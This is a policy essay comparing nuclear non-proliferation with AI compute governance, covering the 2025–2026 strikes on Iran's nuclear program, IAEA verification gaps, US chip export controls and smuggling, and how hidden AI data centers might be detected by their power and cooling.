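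The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group that analyzes satellite images of nuclear sites, estimated that the June 2025 strikes on Iran knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). The institute saw "no identifiable route" to producing weapons-grade uranium at the plants that had held them. Israel also killed at least 14 leading nuclear scientists, nine of them on the first day, according to an Israeli ambassador cited in CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*.

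The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent on 13 June 2025. At 60 percent enrichment, that amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The strikes may have buried much of this material, but there is no sign that they destroyed it.

The surviving stock matters because most of the work of enriching it to weapons grade is already done. By the formula used earlier for natural uranium, one significant quantity at 90 percent takes about 5,360 SWU. If Iran started with 60 percent material and left tails of 20 percent, it would need only about 62 SWU and 49 kilograms of feed. The stock would be enough for nine such batches, close to the IAEA's figure of ten bombs. Iran's early centrifuges have delivered only about 0.9 SWU a year each, well below the 3 SWU implied by Wood, Glaser and Kemp's calculation for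 Natanz. Even at the lower rate, about 830 of them could enrich one batch in a month, so a program that had lost about 96 percent of its machines could still be dangerous.

To make a bomb from enriched gas, Iran would still have to turn the gas into metal and build a working weapon. The strikes hit conversion plants and scientists as well as centrifuges. This helps explain why official estimates run to months rather than weeks. *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (Arab News, 2026) reports that US agencies believed before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterward estimated nine months to a year. The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need once it decided to build one.

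Other estimates are much longer. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that two independent experts, James Acton and Jeffrey Lewis, thought Iran could still build a weapon in a year, while Israel's Atomic Energy Commission claimed a setback of "many years." The director of the CIA reportedly agreed with the Israelis. These estimates are hard to compare, partly because, as CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* explains, American analysts tend to time a deliverable weapon, whereas Israeli analysts time a crude device. But a crude device should take less time, so this difference can't explain why Israel's estimate is longer. The two sides must also disagree about what survived, or about how well Iran could use it.

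David Albright, who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, makes the best case for a long setback. In June 2026, Iran International quoted him as saying that the centrifuge program "as it was no longer exists" and that only remnants are left. He also argues that killing scientists destroys practical skill but not published knowledge, which fits the evidence on tacit knowledge from earlier programs. If he is right, Iran's first attempt at a weapon might fail. But the fast route needs only a small plant and a fraction of the old workforce, and outsiders can't rule out that Iran still has both.

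### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, two days after the latest round of nuclear talks. President Trump said Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program. He presented no evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*.

CSIS's *Operation Epic Fury and the Remnants of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes a much broader war, with attacks on Iran's leadership, military installations and missile factories as well as what remained of the nuclear program. Satellite images showed damage to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. The enrichment plants, already in ruins, suffered little new damage. The Jerusalem Post reports that the attackers concentrated instead on places where Iran might turn enriched uranium into a weapon.

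Two months into the war, the US still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a nuclear weapon. Arab News suggests that the attackers had few nuclear targets left that they could easily and safely destroy. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, said in the article that Iran probably keeps its nuclear material in underground sites too deep for American bombs. US officials considered sending troops to retrieve it.

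The estimate may understate what the war achieved. Iran lost air defenses, so it would have more trouble protecting a rush to build a bomb, and damage to weapon development is harder to measure than damage to centrifuges. But the war also led to a global energy crisis when Iran choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The two sides agreed to a truce in April, but by November they had not begun negotiating limits on the nuclear program.

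### What inspectors can still verify

Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The visits stopped when the bombing began, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which maintains that Iran has no right to do so. The agency negotiated a partial return of inspectors in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement two months later.

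For a while, Iran let inspectors into the sites that had not been bombed. By late February 2026 they had visited each of these at least once, except for a power plant under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). The new war ended that access, and inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

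| Item | What the IAEA knew before the strikes | What it can verify in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | An estimated 440.9 kg, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg | Neither the amount nor the location |
| Uranium gas enriched to 20% or less | An estimated 8,599.6 kg | Neither the amount nor the location |
| Centrifuges | Machines at declared enrichment plants | Nothing |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 | Nothing |
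| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran's declaration, made on 12 June 2025 | Neither its exact location nor its condition |
| Bushehr power station | Regular inspections | Regular inspections, with interruptions |

Inspectors should normally check highly enriched uranium every month, but they have not checked Iran's for well over a year, leaving outsiders to estimate where it is. In August, Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* reported the Institute for Science and International Security's best guess that 265 to 287 kilograms of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms was at Fordow. By that estimate, at least 74 kilograms is somewhere else, enough for one bomb.

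The new enrichment plant at Isfahan is an especially serious gap in what inspectors know. Iran told the IAEA about it the day before the first Israeli strikes, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that diplomats suspect the plant is in the same tunnels as the uranium. The uranium and the centrifuges to enrich it further could therefore be close together, but the centrifuges could also have been destroyed or never installed.

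The IAEA said in its latest report, dated 13 November 2026, that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, though this does not mean that Iran has done so. The report proposes a gradual return of inspectors, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). The agency's board had already referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

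Iran's ambassador told the board that the inspectors' loss of knowledge "has a cause," the bombing of sites they had been monitoring, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. This argument is partly self-serving, because Iran had shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops four years earlier and could let them back into the bombed sites at any time. But because of the attacks, nobody outside Iran can now find a stockpile that inspectors had previously weighed. A fair account of the time the attacks gained has to include that loss.

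Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted a 3.67 percent limit on enrichment, shipped out most of its enriched uranium and removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges. The Obama administration calculated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough material for one weapon, up from two or three months. The estimates for the 2025 bombing also include the time to build the weapon, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the agreement gave roughly as much warning as the bombing, and it let inspectors see whether Iran was using that time to work toward a weapon. Its weakness was political, as the United States withdrew in 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

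### Perhaps few countries wanted the bomb

All this concerns governments that pursued a weapon or came close to one, but most governments did neither. Carl Robichaud, who has spent much of his career funding work on nuclear security, argues in Asterisk that only nine states have nuclear weapons because the great majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against them.

Early forecasters overestimated how many countries would build nuclear weapons because they assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a military nuclear capability by the 1970s. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and the incentive to follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

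Robichaud gives several reasons for this restraint. The United States promised to defend allies that stayed non-nuclear, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. Export controls and inspections, backed by the threat of sanctions or force, made a program slower and riskier. He thinks a growing norm against nuclear weapons may have mattered even more. He puts little trust in barriers alone, since "a careful cheater is likely to succeed given enough patience."

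An essay on the trouble with nuclear analogies for AI, apparently from Foreign Affairs and published in Russian by the news site Minval in 2026, gives more weight to superpower pressure. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned their early programs because the United States threatened to end its military support if they refused and offered protection and market access if they agreed. Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much. Argentina and Brazil changed course after they became democracies. The nonproliferation system could do almost nothing to stop determined governments that could withstand outside pressure, as in India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

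This is persuasive for countries like Sweden, which gave up its plans before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. It also fits Japan, which has never built a bomb even though it owns tonnes of separated plutonium and no supplier is holding it back.

In other cases, it is harder to separate the effect of denial on the supply of technology from changes in a government's demand for a bomb. In the 1970s, Washington pressed South Korea partly to stop it from buying a French reprocessing plant, which combined technology denial with pressure from an ally. Export controls can also make a program so expensive that a government no longer thinks it worthwhile. Historians would then see a government that chose not to build a bomb, even though the controls influenced that choice. Delay can also allow time for demand to fall. Argentina and Brazil had not finished a weapon when their military rulers left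 power, and the civilians who replaced them were free to pursue other goals.

Denial seems to have mattered most for governments that had some interest in a bomb but limited skill, money or patience. It was mostly unnecessary against governments that had no such interest, and it failed against those that would make almost any sacrifice to get a bomb.

### Where denial gained the most time

A program is easiest to hold back when it depends on a few sites. Germany's wartime reactor scientists needed heavy water, and their only source was a plant in occupied Norway, which Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers attacked repeatedly. Iran had declared 22 nuclear facilities and had put some of the most important ones underground. An attack, or even the threat of one, can make later attacks harder by leading a country to move sites underground. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says it built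 its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Iran may now dig deeper. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names a tunnel complex called Pickaxe Mountain as a possible location for a rebuilt centrifuge program.

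Damage from an attack lasts longer when the target relies on foreign suppliers, because the attacker can also press them not to help rebuild. France at first offered to rebuild Osirak but never did. Iraq bombed the unfinished power station at Bushehr several times during its war with Iran in the 1980s, and West Germany then refused to let the original builder return. The station did not start up until 2011, after Russia had taken over the work. Iran makes its own centrifuges, so it does not depend on a foreign company to replace the ones it lost.

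Timing also matters. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 before it started running, and Syria is not known to have built another. By 2025, Iran had decades of experience and a large stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium, neither of which Israel or the United States could reliably destroy from the air.

The delay also tends to be short unless outside pressure continues. Iraq rebuilt its nuclear program after a single Israeli air strike on a reactor in 1981. It did not rebuild after 1991, when UN inspectors dismantled the program and years of inspections, sanctions and air patrols followed. This was probably the most complete success of denial by force, but it required Iraq's defeat in a war, a long international effort and great hardship for ordinary Iraqis. Even then, outsiders could not be sure it had worked, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear program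 that had ended in 1991.

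## Are AI chips as scarce as fissile material?

Nuclear denial gained the most time against programs that relied on a few foreign suppliers. By that standard AI looks like an easier target, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced AI chips. But those companies produce millions of chips a year, and a buyer can use a chip for years, rent it out or sell it on. Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips from China, with more success in limiting how many China gets than in keeping them out altogether.

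### Few companies can make them

Chipmakers print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. Older machines use 193-nanometer light, which can't print such fine lines in one pass. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. ASML sold 44 of these machines in 2024.

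A fabrication plant then builds up each chip in dozens of layers over several months. The hard part is achieving a high yield, the share of chips that work. Two plants with the same machines can have very different yields, because much of the skill is tacit, like the skill that Japan's centrifuge engineers lacked.

The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked and wired vertically so that data reaches the processor much faster than from ordinary memory. Advanced packaging joins these stacks to the processor on a shared base, with wiring too fine for a normal circuit board. For much of 2023 and 2024, a shortage of packaging capacity limited how many AI chips Nvidia could sell.

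| Step | Companies at the leading edge |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | One: ASML |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | Three: TSMC, Samsung and Intel, with TSMC making most AI chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Three: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC does most of it, and a few others, such as Intel, Samsung, ASE and Amkor, can do some |

New capacity takes years to build. TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020, started construction in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024, although it had decades of experience and could buy from every supplier. A country that must develop its own lithography machines has to wait much longer. The Dutch government has kept ASML's EUV machines out of China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine.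 The prototype had not yet made a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

Haydn Belfield writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps of the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled dual-use nuclear item has 6 to 59 makers. The key AI companies are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so an agreement among five friendly governments would cover them.

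Belfield's nuclear numbers, which he takes from a 2019 study, are for suppliers of equipment that a weapons program might use, such as machine tools and vacuum pumps. They don't cover sellers of fissile material, of which there are very few. A count of suppliers also leaves out whether a buyer could use a cruder substitute. If Kemp is right that a 1960s centrifuge is good enough for a bomb, then even a monopoly on modern centrifuges would not stop a determined state. An AI developer with chips a tenth as fast, however, needs at least ten times as many, along with the buildings and power to run them. In this respect, AI chips may be harder to replace than one would infer from Belfield's numbers.

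EUV machines are not irreplaceable, though. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument that manufacturers could produce high-end chips without them, at a significant loss of efficiency. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC already uses a similar approach, making good chips with older machines that print a fine pattern in several passes, but this is slower and produces more waste.

### The argument that chips can't be controlled

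In an AI Frontiers essay, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI. They accept that a few companies dominate the chip supply chain, but doubt that this can last. They argue that smuggling already undermines controls on chips, and that the controls create an incentive to supply substitutes. They add that freely available models may soon be good enough for most businesses and many military tasks, which would give states less need to acquire controlled chips.

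Part of their contrast with nuclear technology is mistaken. They describe plutonium and enriched uranium as specialized minerals, and say that nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials found in a few places. But uranium ore is common, and the plutonium used in bombs isn't mined. Fissile material is scarce because it is hard to make, and advanced chips are scarce for the same reason. If manufacturing difficulty is a basis for controlling one, it is also a basis for controlling the other.

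Their commercial argument is more convincing. Khan's network sold centrifuge technology for profit, but its only possible customers were a few governments, whereas thousands of companies want AI chips. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That was about three times the price a year earlier. A trader who could still get a server at the old price would make about $600,000 by reselling it.

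Yet smuggling does less damage to chip controls than it would to nuclear controls, which have to be almost perfect. If 1 percent of the plutonium that passes through a large reprocessing plant in a year went missing, somebody might have enough for ten bombs. If 1 percent of the world's AI chips were smuggled, the buyers would have roughly 1 percent of the world's AI compute. That might be enough to run a stolen model, but it would not match what the largest developers have. Chip controls can therefore leak quite a lot and still keep a rival behind.

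Sastry and colleagues, who favor chip controls, acknowledge that uranium is easier to control in several ways. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect at a border, and inspectors can't use the methods that identify nuclear material by its emissions. Enriched uranium also has fewer uses than a highly capable model. Governments built the nuclear institutions over decades, mostly in response to crises, and those institutions are still a patchwork.

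### Which chips should a control cover?

A government that restricts nuclear technology can usually leave power stations alone. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that a clear line between civil and military programs makes non-proliferation much easier, and that AI has no such line. Under agreements with the United States, nearly 50 countries receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium. The nuclear line is blurrier than the article claims, since some civil operators reprocess fuel. But there is no real equivalent for AI chips, because the same chips can train both medical and military models.

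Regulators can at least separate AI chips from most other electronics. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. AI chips are hardest to separate from the graphics processors in gaming computers, which do the same kind of arithmetic.

Gaming cards differ from AI chips mainly in memory and connections. Nvidia's RTX 4090, its top gaming card of 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory. Its H200 AI chip has 141 gigabytes, reads them nearly five times as fast, and exchanges data with other chips through special links that the gaming card lacks. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which just fits in one H200 but would need six gaming cards. Rounding each weight to half a byte, usually with some loss of quality, shrinks the model to 35 gigabytes, which fits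 on two gaming cards.

People can use gaming cards to run medium-sized models, adapt them to new tasks and train small models from scratch. But frontier training requires tens of thousands of chips to constantly exchange results, and gaming cards would spend much of their time waiting for data.

Because the difference is one of degree, the rules have to set a numerical limit, and any limit will misclassify some products. The RTX 4090 exceeded the American performance limit of October 2023, so Nvidia made a slower version for China. More recently, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and allowed under the export rules. CNA puts their combined list price at over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 a card. Internet companies would be unlikely to spend that much on cards they could not use for AI.

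Another option is to regulate what the customer does with the chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the latest American rule, from November 2026, restricts data centers that rent compute to Chinese companies but exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a user. Enforcing that exemption requires checking that the customer runs nothing else on the same chips.

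### The chips already sold

Export controls apply mainly to new chips, and many older ones are already in use. No government publishes an inventory. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that all the AI chips sold so far had the computing power of more than 15 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, and that the total was growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate it would reach nearly 50 million by the end of 2026, and about 70 percent of it would be less than a year old. Nvidia's revenue is consistent with rapid growth. It reached $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

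Epoch researchers compiled a list of AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. Companies owned about 80 percent, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. But the list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total, and Chinese owners have good reasons not to disclose their machines.

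Suppose China did have 15 percent, could get no more chips, and everyone else's stock kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. China's share would fall to about 5 percent after one year and below 2 percent after two, even if none of its chips broke. This is why Belfield says that advanced chips are hard to stockpile. A developer who wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying them. Fissile material stays useful for much longer. Half of a stock of plutonium-239 is still there after 24,000 years, and 8 kilograms of it is as useful for a bomb as it ever was, however much other countries have produced since.

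The calculation measures only how far China would fall behind others. China would keep the capability it already has, since a cluster that could train a given model in 2024 can still train it in 2026, and can train a more capable one with better methods. If the aim is to keep a rival from reaching some dangerous level of capability, cutting off new chips may be too late if the rival's existing stock is already large enough.

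Chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days and attributed about 59 percent of them to problems with the processors or their memory. Even if every such problem had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 10 percent of its chips in a year at that rate, and a restart or repair fixes many faults. Large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. Most chips therefore become outdated well before they fail. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best designs at the end of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, and two generations behind by November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

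Governments could have more control over chips after their sale if manufacturers built restrictions into the hardware. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes limits on chip production, along with chips that enforce a ceiling on training runs or need a license to operate. Because there are so few manufacturers, all new chips could in principle have such features within a few years, but the millions already sold would still lack them.

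### Export controls since 2022

The American controls on chip sales to China are the closest thing to a test of chip denial, though an untidy one, because the US government has repeatedly changed them. The first rules, in October 2022, restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links but were otherwise about as powerful. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

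A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link-speed test, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. It added a limit on performance density, or performance relative to chip size, to stop buyers from getting around the rules by combining many small chips. BIS also extended the license requirement to 43 countries to prevent resale through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, with exceptions for close allies and caps for many other countries. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models.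 The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it, including the controls on weights, in November 2026.

Smuggling grew as the rules expanded. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little is known about the Smuggling trade. Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 in a case that included the export of 400 older Nvidia chips. A month later the Justice Department announced a case in Texas over at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. In March 2026, New York prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in a far larger case, alleging that about $2.5 billion of servers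 had gone to a Southeast Asian company as part of a scheme to supply China. If the allegations are true, a single channel may have handled tens of thousands of chips.

There is also some technical evidence that Chinese developers use banned hardware. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study of leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The researchers found numerical patterns suggesting that the developers had trained the models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell these chips, the generation after the H200, to China. Such patterns could at most identify the type of chip, not whether the chips were in China or a Chinese company had rented them abroad.

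Renting may have been the larger gap in the controls. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's top importers of American AI chips while Chinese companies rented time in data centers there, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a license to supply any data center anywhere that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute, about 750 H100s or H200s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

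*Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies thought the new restrictions might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, or about a tenth of the company's current annualized revenue. That is several times what Nvidia was earning from licensed sales to China, so the forecast suggests that Chinese demand had largely moved abroad. Nvidia expects no loss, because other customers are waiting for the chips.

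The new rule also applies to some chips already in use. A data center that already serves Chinese companies above the limit must get a license within 90 days, even if it installed its chips years ago. Foreign owners have a reason to comply, because they will want to buy the next generation of chips and could lose access to it. The United States has much less influence over owners in China, who can't legally buy the newest chips anyway.

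### When China turned the chips down

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule that followed in January limited these exports to half the quantity sold to American customers and required independent testing in the United States. Eligible chips also faced a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the country. Tom's Hardware reports that American officials seem to have hoped limited sales would weaken China's drive to make its own chips.

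The Chinese government then held up most of the imports itself, because it did not want to depend more on American technology. By November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for the CNA article. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending in October, then said it had stopped shipping these chips and gave no reason. If that quarter's sales had paid for the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost only $4,000, so either most of the stockpile belongs to other quarters or other accounts, or the estimate is too high.

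Beijing turned away chips that Chinese manufacturers can't yet replace. A senior US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The Hong Kong stockpile would hold three times as many chips, and better ones. Even Huawei's output depended partly on a failure of the controls. CSIS estimated in 2025 that TSMC had unknowingly made more than 2 million processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon that go into finished chips) for Huawei through an intermediary. The November 2026 rule accordingly makes it harder for chip manufacturers to accept orders from designers that lack American approval.

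### What did the controls delay?

China's chip industry is behind. The H200 went on sale in 2024, and CNA reports that Chinese chips still can't match some of its capabilities, which implies a gap of at least two years. Export controls don't explain the whole gap, since Chinese manufacturers were already well behind in 2022. Lithography restrictions probably matter most, because they limit how many advanced chips any Chinese company can make, however good its designs. If China's own EUV machines are ready around 2030, the Dutch decision of 2019 will have delayed China by roughly a decade.

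The ban on selling finished chips has achieved less. It probably kept Chinese developers short of compute, since they pay triple for an aging server and order millions of weaker graphics cards, though Beijing's own import limits have also pushed up prices. The Indian Express reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule on rented compute "sets everyone back in China." But these companies still trained competitive models. Any delay to the models is more likely to be months than years, and nobody can measure it well, because the developers could also turn to smuggled chips, rented chips and better training methods.

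The controls also gave China a reason to accept short-term losses to become self-sufficient. Chinese firms worked harder on their own AI chips after 2022, and the government now reserves part of the market for them by keeping out chips that Washington was willing to sell. Once Iran could make its own centrifuges, force became its rivals' main way to set the program back. China is still several years from a comparable position in chips, mainly because it has not yet made a working chip with its own EUV machine.

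## Can a large AI project be hidden or scattered over many sites?

Because some chips get past export controls, a government that wants to hold back a rival's AI also needs to know what the rival is doing with the chips it has. If all the chips are in one giant building, anyone with good satellite pictures can probably find it. The rival might disguise the building, or spread the chips over many smaller sites that train a single model together.

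### How much power one site needs

Outside analysts estimated that the largest training runs of 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 can do almost 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision that developers commonly use for training, but chips in a large cluster spend a lot of time waiting for data, and 40 percent of the peak rate is a respectable result. At that rate, one H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so finishing a run of this size in 90 days takes about 160,000 H100s.

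Each H100 accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, so the whole site draws about 225 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, and at that rate the site would draw 208 megawatts. A small centrifuge plant that makes one bomb's worth of uranium a year draws only 60 to 80 kilowatts, so by either estimate the AI site needs roughly 3,000 times as much power.

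Spreading the training run over a year instead of 90 days would reduce the power needed to about 55 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement in chip energy efficiency of about 1.6 times a year, so chips three years newer than the H100 would need about a quarter of the power for the same work. Together, these changes bring the site's power needs down to roughly 14 megawatts. But a developer who takes a year to finish a run that its competitors finish in three months will fall behind them. The slow approach suits a developer who wants to reach a particular level of capability and doesn't mind getting there late.

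### What shows from outside

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes the data center features an analyst can recognize in images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or better. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area, with a flat, pale roof. A substation with transformers often stands nearby, and backup diesel generators line the walls in regular rows. Cooling towers have round fans several feet across. A warehouse can be just as big, but it has trucks and loading docks around the edges. Some of these features can be missing, since in hot, dry countries, for example, the substation may be indoors and the power plant may be miles away.

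Construction is another sign, because satellite images taken months apart show land being cleared and buildings going up. The Federation of American Scientists tracked one site in the United Arab Emirates and studied another in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match the images.

The builder also has to buy a great deal besides chips. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the records of companies that supply specialized data center components. The project also needs electricians, engineers and researchers, any of whom might reveal it. A utility would notice a new customer who wanted 225 megawatts.

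The builder could generate power on site instead of buying it from a utility. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a government might manage this secretly. But nearly all the electricity a data center uses becomes heat, and a reactor typically gives off about twice as much waste heat as the electricity it produces. An on-site reactor would therefore hide the site from the power company but make it give off about three times as much heat. Putting everything underground would hide the halls, but the site would still have to release its heat above ground.

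Epoch AI already tracks large American data centers with satellite images, permits and company disclosures. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch's researchers count and measure a site's cooling fans, then use a model to estimate its power use. The true cooling capacity can be twice or half the estimate, so a site estimated at 225 megawatts might hold anywhere from 80,000 to 320,000 H100s. Epoch also acknowledges that some data centers are too obscure for it to find, even though the United States has public permits and a free press.

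### The smaller the site, the harder the search

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how the outward signs of a data center fade as it shrinks. It measures size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power, and assumes about 1 kilowatt of power for each.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
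|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioners, on a site that fits in a 12-meter container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A 10-megawatt site stands out because of its cooling. Its chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A 1-megawatt site looks much like the buildings around it. Electricity records don't help much with the smallest sites either, because millions of ordinary businesses use around 100 kilowatts. Steady use day and night is a clue, but refrigerated warehouses and telephone exchanges also draw power steadily.

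The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one experiment. Joshua Clymer built a program to classify satellite images. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below. Four is a very small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that intelligence agencies may have abilities that public research does not reflect. But recognizing a data center in a picture that somebody has already chosen is easier than finding one somewhere in China.

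### How much could a government hide?

The discussion so far assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone were, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. A cluster of 100,000 could finish the example run in about five months, while a cluster of 10,000 would need four years.

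Sales records further limit how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch AI has located the data centers housing only about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but it has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, and a high one, since a million H100s could do six of the example runs at once.

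The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI compute China could hide from a future agreement with the United States. A passage quoted in the discussion of its *Additional research for Plan A* describes a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The group thinks this effort could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which does not account for the chance that someone discovers the project later. If that is at most 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, the total must exceed 100 million H100-equivalents, so the estimate must be for a date when chips are far more plentiful than now.

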